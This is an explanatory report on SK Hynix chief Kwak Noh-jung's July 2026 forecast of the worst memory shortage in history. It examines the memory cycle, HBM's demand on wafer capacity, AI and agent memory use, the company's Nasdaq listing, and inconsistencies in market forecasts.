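# SK Hynix CEO Kwak Noh-jung's July 2026 forecast of the worst memory shortage in history

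## What are memory chips, and why does their supply swing between glut and shortage?

On 10 July 2026 Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, forecast that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the history of the memory industry, as Yang and Li (2026) reported for Reuters in *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*. Memory chips are the semiconductors that hold data in a computer, phone or server, while processors do the calculating. A handful of companies make almost all of them, and the industry has repeatedly swung between shortage and glut. SK Hynix's creditors had to rescue it after a glut in 2001. It lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, then in 2025 made its largest annual profit up to that point.

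### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

Two kinds of chip make up nearly all of the memory market. Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the fast working memory that holds the data a processor is using. Each DRAM cell stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly, and the data disappear when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power. It is slower than DRAM but cheaper per bit, and is used for storage in phones and in the solid-state drives of laptops and data centers. DRAM brought in 77% of SK Hynix's revenue in 2025 and NAND flash 21%, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share sale.

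High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked in layers, eight or twelve in the recent HBM3E generation, and joined by electrodes that run through microscopic holes in the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as those Nvidia sells. A short, very wide connection carries data to the processor much faster than an ordinary memory module could. Without HBM, a powerful GPU sits idle much of the time because data arrive too slowly, a bottleneck engineers call the memory wall. All other DRAM, including the chips in servers, PCs and phones, is called conventional DRAM.

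Besides HBM, an AI server uses conventional server DRAM for its general-purpose processor and solid-state drives made from NAND flash for storage. Demand from AI therefore extends across a memory maker's whole product range.

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) estimates that HBM costs roughly three times as much to manufacture as conventional DRAM. In 2025, HBM's higher price more than made up for this, at over five times that of conventional DRAM per gigabyte, according to the research firm Gartner. By the second quarter of 2026, conventional DRAM had become so expensive that TechInsights found the two selling at nearly the same price.

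### Wafers and bits

A memory chip passes through two kinds of factory. In a fab, machines build the circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across, through several hundred steps of patterning, etching and coating. The work happens in a cleanroom because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The finished wafers then go to a packaging plant, which tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart, connects and seals the good ones, and tests them again. HBM chips are also stacked at this stage. When a company announces a new "chip plant", it matters which kind it is, because a packaging plant can relieve a bottleneck in stacking but only a fab makes new memory.

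The industry states a fab's capacity in wafers per month, since wafers are what the machines process. Customers want bits, however, and the number of bits on a wafer keeps changing. Roughly:

bit output = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × bits per chip

An imaginary fab processes 100,000 wafers a month, each holding 1,000 chips of 2 gigabytes. If its yield, the share of chips that work, is 90%, it produces 180 million gigabytes a month. If its engineers shrink the circuits so that 1,200 chips fit on a wafer, output rises to 216 million gigabytes without a new building or extra wafers. Switching to HBM reduces output, because HBM takes up more wafer capacity per bit.

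Revenue is a poor guide to memory supply because it also reflects prices. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue rose 24.5% from the previous quarter, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, estimated that the number of bits shipped grew only about 4%, as 박 (2026) reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, so most of the revenue growth came from higher prices. Whether the world is short of memory depends on how bit supply compares with bit demand.

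### Who makes memory, and how they sell it

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate DRAM. TrendForce put their shares of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6%, or 87% in total. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China is fourth and nearly doubled its share in a year. The table combines Counterpoint's third-quarter numbers, from 박, with earlier ones from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

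| Maker | DRAM revenue share, Q3 2025 | DRAM revenue share, Q3 2026 | HBM share, Q2 2025 | HBM share, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 29% | 64% | 50% |
| Micron | 26% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | 5% | 9% | – | – |

The remaining DRAM makers are small. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, all Taiwanese, use older production processes and fill the gaps in supply that the big three leave as they move to newer processes. Their business has also been excellent, but Nanya's third-quarter revenue was about $4.2 billion, compared with Samsung's $72.8 billion.

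NAND flash has more large suppliers. Samsung led the market in the third quarter of 2026 with 28% of revenue, followed by SK Hynix with 19%. Kioxia of Japan had 15% and Yangtze Memory (YMTC) of China had 13%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026). The other large suppliers are Micron and Sandisk, both American.

Few firms make DRAM, partly because fabs are extremely expensive and partly because earlier gluts drove weaker firms out of business. Japan's last big DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. Having so few makers also invites suspicion of collusion. In June 2026 a group of indirect buyers filed a class action in California against SK Hynix and two other makers, alleging that they had conspired since about October 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM and inflate its price. SK Hynix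 intends to contest the suit.

Big customers, such as PC makers and cloud providers (companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), pay a contract price for memory, which they usually negotiate with the maker each quarter. The spot price, for immediate delivery, applies to a much smaller volume and tends to react faster to news. Under a long-term agreement (LTA), a buyer reserves memory for a year or more ahead, sometimes with a price ceiling.

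### How a shortage turns into a glut

When demand exceeds supply, buyers bid against each other for chips. One maker's conventional DRAM can usually replace another's, so prices rise across the whole market, and profits rise with them. Every maker sees the same prices and order books, so they all decide to expand at about the same time.

Building new fabs takes years. SK Hynix began building the first fab at its new site in Yongin in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom there in early 2027, but it will then still have to install production machinery. When the whole industry is ordering, some of that machinery takes over a year to arrive. Meanwhile the shortage persists, and high prices lead makers to order more. They also move their existing fabs to finer circuits, which produces more bits from the same number of wafers.

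Then much of the new capacity opens at once. If demand has kept growing as expected, the market absorbs it. But demand for memory depends on sales of phones, PCs and servers, which depend on the wider economy. If sales have weakened in the meantime, the extra memory arrives when buyers want less, and prices collapse.

Makers are slow to cut back at this point. Most of the cost of a fab is in the building and the machines, so idling a production line saves little money, and each maker would rather a competitor cut first. SK Hynix tells investors that it can cut spending on factories and research only so far in a downturn without falling behind. Losses eventually stop new projects. Demand then recovers, customers use up their stocks, and a few years later the industry has built too little.

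The SK hynix prospectus, dated 6 July 2026, gives much the same account of how gluts arise and lists it first among the risks to the business. Kwak made his forecast four days later.

Some analysts think the swings will be milder from now on. TechInsights expects long-term agreements to make large buyers less reliant on the spot market, which could reduce volatility. SK Hynix points to the growing share of memory bought by business customers, whose spending on AI and cloud computing follows long-term plans. By Gartner's count, that share rose from 26.5% in 2020 to 43.1% in 2025. The argument has some merit, since a data-center operator with a five-year building program is a steadier customer than a shopper choosing a phone. But the shift also makes memory makers more dependent on a smaller group of buyers who are all spending on the same thing and could all cut back at once.

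### SK Hynix from rescue to record profit

SK Hynix began in 1983 as Hyundai Electronics, part of the Hyundai conglomerate. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the South Korean government pressed the country's chipmakers to consolidate, and in 1999 Hyundai took over the memory business of its rival LG. The merger loaded the company with debt, as Gordon (2026) recounts in *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest U.S. share sale*. In 2001 a worldwide glut sent DRAM prices plunging, and the company, by then renamed Hynix, nearly collapsed. Its creditors cancelled some of the debt, gave it more time and lower interest on some, and swapped some for shares. They still held shares in February 2012, when SK Telecom, the mobile operator of the SK conglomerate, bought out their remaining stake.

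In 2013, SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip with the American processor company AMD. The chip was expensive and had few uses at the time, and Yang and Li describe the company's big bets on it as "once scorned".

Before those bets paid off, the company went through another slump. Memory sold well in 2021 and the first half of 2022, then demand weakened and prices began to drop. In the first quarter of 2023 SK Hynix sold about 20% fewer bits of DRAM than in the previous quarter, at an average price nearly a fifth lower. Nick Einhorn of the research firm Renaissance Capital recalls in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner* that its gross margin that year was negative. In other words, its chips sold for less than they cost to make. The prospectus has the figures for that year and the two that followed, in trillions of won:

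| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 32.8 | 66.2 | 97.1 |
| Net profit or loss | −9.1 | 19.8 | 42.9 |
| Capital spending | 8.3 | 15.9 | 27.5 |

Capital spending more than tripled in two years, close behind the recovery in profit. This is the investment phase of the cycle.

Every maker benefited from the recovery in conventional memory, but HBM gave SK Hynix an advantage over its rivals. It was the first to mass-produce HBM3 and then HBM3E, the generations Nvidia needed for its AI processors, just as demand for those processors surged. An early lead in HBM is hard to overcome because customers test each supplier's product at length before approving it and often work with the memory maker from the first stages of a design, which makes changing suppliers costly. By the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 64% of the HBM market.

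SK hynix announced an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won (about $31 billion) for 2025, or 49% of revenue. That was roughly double its 2024 profit, and in 2023 the company had made an operating loss. TrendForce's *SK hynix Smashes Records in 2025* (2026) compares the 2025 profit with the provisional 43.5 trillion won of Samsung Electronics, which also sells phones and televisions.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that SK Hynix would remain Nvidia's largest memory supplier. But SK Hynix's lead in the overall HBM market has narrowed. Its share was 50% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Samsung's 33%. Hwang Min-sung, a research director at Counterpoint, expects Samsung to retake first place in 2027 because customers have responded well to its version of HBM4, the next generation.

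## What did Kwak say on 10 July 2026?

SK Hynix's American shares began trading on Nasdaq on 10 July, and Kwak gave two interviews to mark the occasion. He gave Reuters the forecast about 2027 and another about the years after 2030, and he talked to Bloomberg about the contracts his customers were signing.

### Two forecasts of different scope

Yang and Li quote Kwak as forecasting that 2027 would be "the worst year in the industry's history from the supply perspective". He added that "customer demand will remain higher than our supply capacity even beyond 2030", and that the company was doing its best to solve the problem.

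Kwak's forecast for 2027 covers the whole industry, but his longer-term forecast only compares SK Hynix's capacity with demand from the company's own customers. Buyers that SK Hynix turns away may still find chips at Samsung or Micron. This distinction may not matter much for conventional DRAM, because one maker is unlikely to stay short for years while its rivals have interchangeable chips to spare. It matters more for HBM, where changing suppliers is slow, so SK Hynix could have more buyers than it can supply even if there were enough memory worldwide.

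Kwak gave no figure for the shortage in either forecast and did not explain how he was ranking 2027 against earlier shortages. Yang and Li took him to mean the largest shortfall of supply against demand, which is the natural reading, but "from the supply perspective" could also describe a year in which production grows unusually slowly. The forecast for the years after 2030 is even less specific, because it has no end date and a very small shortfall would make it true.

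Some headlines changed Kwak's meaning. Tom's Hardware's headline, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026), continues "forecasts crunch to last until 2030", although the article quotes Kwak as saying "even beyond 2030". "Until 2030" implies that the shortage will ease in 2030, which Kwak did not say. "Crunch" also makes a remark about one company's capacity read like a forecast for the whole market. Reuters kept "beyond 2030" in its headline but wrote that demand would "outstrip supply" without saying whose supply.

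The shorter wording may have come from Chey Tae-won, chairman of the SK conglomerate, who spoke in March of a shortage lasting until 2030. Tom's Hardware mentions his remarks directly after Kwak's.

### The reasoning behind the forecasts

Kwak told Reuters, "Our customer demand continues to go up, while our capacity has limitations." In the Bloomberg interview, which Quartz (2026) summarizes, he said customers were signing long-term agreements because they did not expect the shortage to ease soon. He saw this as consistent with SK Hynix's internal projections.

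Kwak gave no figures for demand, but Chey did five days later, at a business forum on the Korean island of Jeju. Chey said customers had asked SK Hynix for 60 to 100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026 (Moon, 2026, *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). Because AI already accounted for more than half of chip consumption, he estimated that total demand would grow by at least 50 to 60%.

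That minimum looks high. If AI takes half of all memory and other demand stays flat, 60% growth in AI's needs raises total demand by 30%, and a doubling raises it by 50%. To reach Chey's figure from the lower end of the requests, AI's share would have to be well above half, or demand from phones, PCs and other devices would have to grow strongly too. Customers also may not buy all they request, and those who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more.

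There were already some doubts about AI demand on the day of the interviews. Yang and Li mention reports that Meta was looking for ways to sell surplus AI computing capacity, which would suggest it was not short of hardware.

The limits on capacity are easier to verify. Kwak told Reuters that a new fab needs enough land, electricity, water and skilled workers at a competitive cost, and that SK Hynix had not yet decided where to build abroad. Chey said at Jeju, "No company has meaningful new capacity coming online next year." SK's clearest explanation for singling out 2027 is that customers want far more memory than in 2026 and hardly any new fabs will be ready to make it.

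The same explanation cannot account for a shortage that lasts past 2030. Chey estimates that new wafer capacity takes four to five years, so a fab started in 2026 should be producing by about 2031. For the shortage to continue after that, demand has to keep outgrowing the new capacity. SK Hynix aims to double its wafer capacity within five years, according to its *Prospectus* (2026), the final document for the US share sale. If it meets that target and still cannot satisfy its customers, they will by then want more than twice as many wafers' worth of memory as it makes today.

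At a press conference in New York on 10 July, Chey argued that memory demand would keep rising until artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) arrives. Kim (2026) reports in *Choi Tae-won* (another spelling of Chey's name) that Chey compared today's AI to a child of four or five. He said that the more people use AI, the more past conversation and intermediate results a model has to keep in memory. He also said that more supply would still lead to a downturn, but for now demand was growing much faster than SK Hynix could expand.

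The long-term agreements are good evidence of what customers expect but weaker evidence that they are right, because customers base their expectations partly on what suppliers tell them. When many customers reserve memory early because they fear a shortage, they make the shortage worse.

### The share sale

SK Hynix had priced its American depositary receipts (ADRs) the evening before, at $149 each. An ADR trades in the United States and represents shares in a foreign company, in this case a tenth of one SK Hynix share. Troise (2026) reports in *Memory chip giant SK Hynix jumps nearly 13% in Wall Street debut* that the company sold 177.9 million ADRs and raised $26.5 billion, in the largest initial share sale in the United States by a foreign company.

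The ADRs represented newly issued shares, equal to about 2.5% of existing shares. At the exchange rate in the prospectus, the closing price in Seoul on 9 July was worth about $142 per ADR, so American buyers paid nearly 5% more than the Korean price. Investors ordered more than seven times the number on offer, according to Quartz. Three investment firms, Baillie Gifford, Coatue and Situational Awareness, had said in advance that they might buy up to $7 billion between them, over a quarter of the total, but they weren't committed to buying any.

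Even so, the stock had fallen in the week before the sale. SK hynix's preliminary prospectus gave the 3 July Seoul price as equivalent to $158 per ADR. At that price, the same number of ADRs would have raised about $28 billion.

The company's official reasons for listing in New York were to widen its investor base and to strengthen its position as a "Core AI Partner", in the words of its press release (SK hynix, 2026). Chey said at his press conference that the listing gave SK Hynix access to more financial partners for future investments and allowed it to offer stock options in ADRs to employees it recruits abroad.

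Until then, the stock had been awkward for Americans to own. They could buy shares in Seoul, which trades outside US hours, or unsponsored ADRs, which banks issue without the company's involvement (Fortune, 2026). Chey also hoped that US investors would reassess the company's value, according to *SK Advances Into Big Tech's Home Turf* (Jo, Lim and Lee, 2026). SK Hynix set aside the proceeds for new fabs, but Morningstar's *SK Hynix* doubts that funding them was the main purpose of the sale.

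### Did Kwak have a reason to exaggerate?

Kwak was introducing his company to new shareholders, and Tom's Hardware points out that SK Hynix would benefit financially from a continuing shortage. He also had to reassure nervous investors, because the stock had fallen 18% in the two weeks before the listing.

But the timing weakens the suspicion that Kwak was talking up the offering itself. SK Hynix had fixed the price on Thursday and he spoke on Friday, so his forecast could not increase the proceeds. It could still support the share price afterwards. The company also had an incentive, both before and after the listing, to predict a shortage, because a customer who believes that 2027 will bring the worst memory shortage in history is more willing to sign a long contract at a high price.

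SK's leaders had been saying much the same for months. On 16 March, at an Nvidia conference in California, Chey told reporters that the shortage came from a lack of wafer capacity. The Korea Times' *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (2026) quotes him as expecting an industry-wide shortfall of "over 20 percent through 2030". *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (Yang, Cherney and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that the shortage "could continue until 2030", with wafers more than 20% short. Neither article makes clear what the 20% is a percentage of.

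| Date (2026) | Speaker | What would fall short | When | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Chey | The industry's wafer capacity | Until or through 2030 | Over 20% |
| 10 July | Kwak | The industry's memory supply | 2027 | No figure |
| 10 July | Kwak | SK Hynix's own capacity | Beyond 2030 | No figure |
| 15 July | Chey | The industry's memory supply | 2027 | No figure, but demand up at least 50–60% |

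The March remarks show that SK did not invent the forecast for the day of the listing. But SK already had the same incentive in March. Chey told reporters in that conversation that SK Hynix was considering a US listing to attract American and other international investors.

Statements from outside SK lend Kwak's forecast only a little support. Sanjay Mehrotra, the chief executive of Micron, said in June that he could not tell when supply would catch up with demand, but Micron profits from a shortage just as SK Hynix does. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also expected AI memory to stay short for several years, is more credible because his company buys the chips, though he too benefits if investors believe AI demand is strong. Yang and Li also cite the optimism about AI spending at Bank of America, which was one of the four lead banks on the share sale. UBS, which was not an underwriter, expected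 DRAM to remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028, a much nearer date than Kwak's.

Talk of an endless shortage also carries risks for SK Hynix. At Jeju, Chey called memory prices "abnormal" and said they had to come down, or "the market shrinks and competitors flood in". He complained of "near-chaotic lobbying" by customers and predicted that governments would soon press other governments for chips. SK Hynix was already facing the June class action over DRAM prices. The company still has an incentive to sound confident, but its chairman's call for lower prices strongly suggests that keeping them high is not its only concern.

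### What the prospectus told investors

SK hynix was much more guarded about the future in its final prospectus, dated the day before the interviews. The company confirmed that demand for its products had exceeded supply "in recent quarters", but warned of the industry's recurring gluts and a possible slowdown in AI investment. It said cloud providers might cut or delay their spending because of the economy, disappointing returns or "a sudden correction following a period of elevated spending".

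The company also warns that customers may be ordering early because they expect a shortage. If they are stockpiling, their orders overstate real demand, and cancellations could follow. This possibility weakens Kwak's argument that customers' eagerness to reserve memory confirms the shortage will last.

According to the prospectus, SK Hynix and its customers typically agree quantities and prices at the time of purchase, and key customers can reduce, delay or cancel orders. These terms don't sound like firm commitments for years ahead, though the long-term agreements Kwak described to Bloomberg may be stricter. A single customer provided 23.9% of the company's revenue in 2025, so a change in one large buyer's plans could noticeably affect sales.

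Demand could also weaken if AI systems come to need less memory. The prospectus cites TurboQuant, a method Google presented in March 2026 for compressing the data that AI models handle, so that a processor can work through more of it with the same memory. Chey said at his New York press conference that better compression would not stop the total amount of stored data from growing.

These warnings are not a prediction of a glut. Companies selling shares in the United States list a wide range of risks because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. But the passage on stockpiling describes a specific way a full order book can give a misleading picture of demand, and Kwak's published remarks do not include that warning.

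SK Hynix also tells investors that it may delay or abandon parts of its expansion if the market weakens. Kwak's forecast for the years after 2030 therefore depends partly on his own company's decisions. If demand is weaker than Kwak expects and SK Hynix builds less in response, its capacity could remain below what customers want even without a boom.

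## Why does AI demand outrun the supply of memory?

AI raises demand for memory while holding back supply. As AI services take on longer tasks, they need more memory of every kind. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, so every wafer a maker moves to HBM leaves less memory for other buyers.

### What AI keeps in memory

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that the processor reads repeatedly as it writes an answer. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. A single Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the model needs at least two processors just to hold its weights.

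The conversation takes up memory too. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for the next one. Engineers call this stored context the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size as:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

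Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, each made of 128 numbers at two bytes per number. This cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All users of one copy of the model share its weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Ten conversations of this length at once would need 420 gigabytes of cache, three times as much memory as the weights.

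Some models need less memory per token. *FlashOffloading* (2026) calculates about 95 kilobytes for a more compact design, less than a third of the Llama figure. A context of a million tokens would still take 98 gigabytes, and AI processors typically have 64 to 128 gigabytes of HBM.

Contexts of that length used to be rare, but agents are making them common. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a web search or a program it has written. After each step, it adds its reasoning, its tool instructions and the results to the context, all of which it has to read at the next step. *Lachesis* (2026) puts the peak context of an agent workload at 29 times that of an ordinary chatbot.

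When the HBM is full, an operator can discard part of the cache and recalculate it later, which uses expensive processor time. The operator can instead move it to the server's conventional DRAM or a solid-state drive. Both are slower, and the system usually has to copy the data back before the processor can use it, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains. In the workload that *Gandalf* (2026) examines, the active cache peaked at 8.6 terabytes, more than a server can practically hold in DRAM, so the paper uses solid-state drives.

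The shortage has spread to NAND flash partly because cloud providers are buying so many solid-state drives. TrendForce expects bit demand for data-center drives to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

### Why agents also need conventional DRAM

An agent's work alternates between the GPU, which runs the model, and an ordinary central processor (CPU), which coordinates the steps and runs the tools. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed five agent workloads on two machines. In a task involving medium-sized molecules, the language model took up 58% of the running time on one machine and 53% on the machine with the faster GPU. The rest went to tools and other work, which a faster GPU does little to shorten.

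Data centers are adding CPUs. TrendForce's May 2026 report *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* estimates that AI servers are moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four or fewer. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 36 CPUs for its 72 GPUs, or one for every two. Each CPU comes with its own conventional DRAM, so if the amount per CPU stays the same, moving from one CPU per eight GPUs to one per four doubles the conventional DRAM per GPU.

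*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) describes how CPUs and GPUs in agent systems sit underused between short bursts of near-full load. Better scheduling could get more work out of the same machines, so operators may not need quite so many.

Still, server sales suggest that the demand is real. Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra told investors in *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that agents had led data centers to add whole racks of CPUs, and racks of storage for context. Micron raised its forecast for 2026 growth in server unit sales from low double digits to a high-teens percentage, and expected traditional servers to grow in the mid-teens. Mehrotra also said that customers had achieved this growth partly by putting less DRAM in each server. They wanted more memory than they could get, so they spread what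 they had over more machines.

### Why HBM takes up so many wafers

Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give HBM a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", the current standard DRAM for servers and PCs. This means the wafer capacity that makes one bit of HBM could have made three bits of DDR5. The ratio rises with each generation of HBM, and by June 2026 Micron's operations chief put it at more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

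Part of the reason is chip size. SK Hynix said in April 2024 that an HBM chip was about twice as large as an ordinary DRAM chip, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] SK Hynix "Priority on Securing HBM Capacity... General DRAM Capacity Limited*. The HBM chip needs room for the vertical connections through the stack and for the wide link to the processor.

Stacking also wastes chips, because one bad layer can ruin all the others. Suppose each chip in a 12-layer stack has a 97% chance of surviving assembly, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that all 12 survive is 0.97¹², or about 69%. Doubling the chip's size and then losing 31% of the stacks would bring the ratio to about 2.9. Small losses at each layer can therefore account for the gap between "twice as large" and "three to one".

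Suppose a maker has 100 wafers, each producing one unit of conventional DRAM, and moves 20 of them to HBM, which needs three wafers to produce one unit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for conventional DRAM | 100 | 80 |
| Wafers for HBM | 0 | 20 |
| Conventional bits | 100 | 80 |
| HBM bits | 0 | 6.7 |
| Total bits | 100 | 86.7 |

The maker is running as many wafers as before, but its total output has fallen by 13%, and buyers of conventional DRAM get 20% less. At a ratio of four to one, total output would fall by 15%.

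Total output is still growing because makers keep fitting more bits on each wafer. In June, Micron expected the industry to ship 20 to 25% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. HBM takes away part of that growth while demand for conventional server DRAM is also rising.

Prices ought to correct some of this. TechInsights found that conventional DRAM and HBM sold at nearly equal prices in the second quarter of 2026. At those prices, a wafer of conventional DRAM brought in about three times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM, so makers would have earned more by moving wafers back to conventional DRAM.

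They could not simply do so, because they had sold their HBM in advance. By December 2025, before most of the rise in conventional prices, Micron had agreed prices and quantities for its entire 2026 HBM supply. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise by 70 to 140% in 2027. Even a 140% rise would not quite close a threefold gap if conventional prices stayed where they were. But makers also have to consider their relationships with Nvidia and other processor companies, which cannot ship AI processors without HBM.

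### Who goes short

TrendForce estimates in DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that HBM and standard server modules will take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026, leaving 49% for phones, PCs, game consoles, cars and everything else.

They also have to compete with the prices data centers pay. TrendForce calculates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about 270% more over 2026, which would make the chips about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. Most of the 2026 rise came in the first half of the year. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) lists increases of 93 to 98% in the first quarter and 53 to 58% in the second, then much smaller ones.

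Phone makers have responded by making fewer phones. TrendForce expects them to produce 1.07 billion in 2026, 14% fewer than in 2025, according to Semiconductor Today's *Q2 smartphone production down just 8% year-on-year, to 275 million units*. TrendForce raised its forecast from 1.05 billion because some consumers had bought early to avoid higher prices, and because some brands had cut production too far and were restoring part of it. The early purchases may reduce sales in 2027.

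The shortage affects cheaper phones most because buyers on tight budgets have little room for a price rise. Wang (2026) reported in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* that brands were dropping low-end and mid-range models, although handset makers thought the fall in shipments might stay below 10%. Expensive phones are also affected. TrendForce (2026) found in *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* that memory had made the parts for Apple's new iPhones more expensive.

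Selling less memory for phones and PCs has been very profitable for memory makers. Revenue at Micron's phone and PC division rose 49% from the previous quarter to $11.5 billion in the quarter it reported in June, even though it shipped fewer bits.

Evertiq reports that PC makers are saving on parts by fitting smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models. By October, TrendForce thought the cost of components had replaced their scarcity as the main danger for laptops in 2027, because it would put off buyers. TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) forecasts that shipments will fall by a few percent. Console makers buy from the same pool of chips and face the same choice between raising prices and accepting lower profits.

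### How weaker consumer demand eases the shortage

When a phone maker cancels an order, another buyer can have the memory, or the fab can use the wafers for server chips. Cancelled orders can free an amount of memory that is large compared with the shortage. TrendForce measures a shortage by the sufficiency ratio, which is supply minus demand as a percentage of demand. In July it put the 2026 ratio for DRAM at only about −1 to −2%, according to DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026).

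If phones would have taken a quarter of all DRAM without a shortage, making 14% fewer of them, with the same memory in each, would cut total demand by 3.5%, more than the remaining gap. The actual reduction is probably smaller because the phones not made are mostly cheap ones with less memory.

A gap of only 1 or 2% can make prices almost quadruple in a year because cloud providers would rather pay several times the old price than leave an expensive AI server unfinished. The ratio also probably counts only what buyers still want at current prices, after many of them have already cut back, so it would leave out memory for phones that were never made.

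TrendForce expects the NAND flash shortage of 4 to 5% in 2026 to become a surplus in the second half of 2027, Circuits Assembly reports, partly because of new production and partly because people are buying fewer phones and laptops. But for DRAM, TrendForce expects server demand to outweigh the weakness in consumer devices and the shortage to widen in 2027.

Phone makers are using up their stocks of flash storage and ordering the minimum needed to stay on good terms with suppliers, but PC makers are still buying aggressively because they expect memory to be scarce in 2027. SK Hynix warns about this kind of early ordering in its prospectus.

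### Can cloud providers keep paying?

Consumer brands can drop a model or fit less memory. If cloud providers also cut back on a large scale, much of the shortage would disappear, so the share of their spending that goes to memory matters. TrendForce expects DRAM and NAND flash to account for 47% of major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

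These figures have an odd implication. If spending in 2026 is 100, they work out as follows:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Memory | 47 | 102 | +117% |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 | −9% |

Non-memory spending includes buildings, power equipment, networks and processors. TrendForce also forecasts that worldwide server shipments will grow by more than 17% in 2027, so cloud providers would have to install more servers while spending less on everything except memory. If non-memory spending also rose by 17%, total spending would have to grow by 64% rather than 50%.

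TrendForce's way of counting memory does not resolve the problem. DRAMeXchange publishes the estimate without defining the share, but names HBM prices as a main cause of the increase. The share therefore seems to include the HBM inside AI processors, which cloud providers buy as part of the processor. In that case, Nvidia's profit margin is part of everything else, which shrinks. But TrendForce expects more expensive memory to give Nvidia more justification for raising its prices.

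A 117% rise in cloud providers' memory spending is also hard to reconcile with forecasts for the whole market. Gartner (2026) expects world memory revenue to rise 28%, from $837 billion in 2026 to $1,076 billion in 2027. TrendForce's own May forecast puts the growth at 44%. If cloud providers account for 40% of the market in 2026, Gartner's numbers imply that they would account for 68% in 2027 and that all other buyers together would spend 31% less than the year before. On TrendForce's numbers, the other buyers would spend about 5% less. A 5% fall is possible if consumer demand stays weak, but a 31% fall would require demand to collapse.

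Prices would have to rise steeply too. TrendForce expects the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by 27% in 2027. If cloud providers' purchases grew at the same rate, they would have to pay about 71% more per bit on average to reach the 117%. Some of that rise would come without further increases in 2027, because prices climbed throughout 2026. By Evertiq's quarterly figures, server DDR5 costs about 21% more in the fourth quarter than its average for the year. Most of the rest would have to come from higher HBM prices, since some long-term agreements now cap the price of other memory.

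Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, gives a lower outside estimate. He expects DRAM to take 30 to 40% of the largest cloud providers' capital spending in 2027, according to TechNews' *SpaceX 投資明星：DRAM 將狂吸資料中心 3-4 成支出* (2026). TrendForce's May forecast puts DRAM at about 70% of all memory revenue that year. If DRAM makes up the same share of cloud providers' memory purchases, Baker's range implies that memory as a whole will take 43 to 57% of their capital spending. With total spending up 50%, spending on everything other than memory would then grow by at least 22%, which fits much better with a plan to install more servers.

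The 68% is therefore more useful as an estimate of what current buying plans would cost than as a forecast of what cloud providers will pay. TrendForce expects the providers to adjust by raising their budgets further or putting less memory in each system. They could reduce memory by using smaller server modules, less HBM on future AI chips, or even chips with a model's design built permanently into the silicon.

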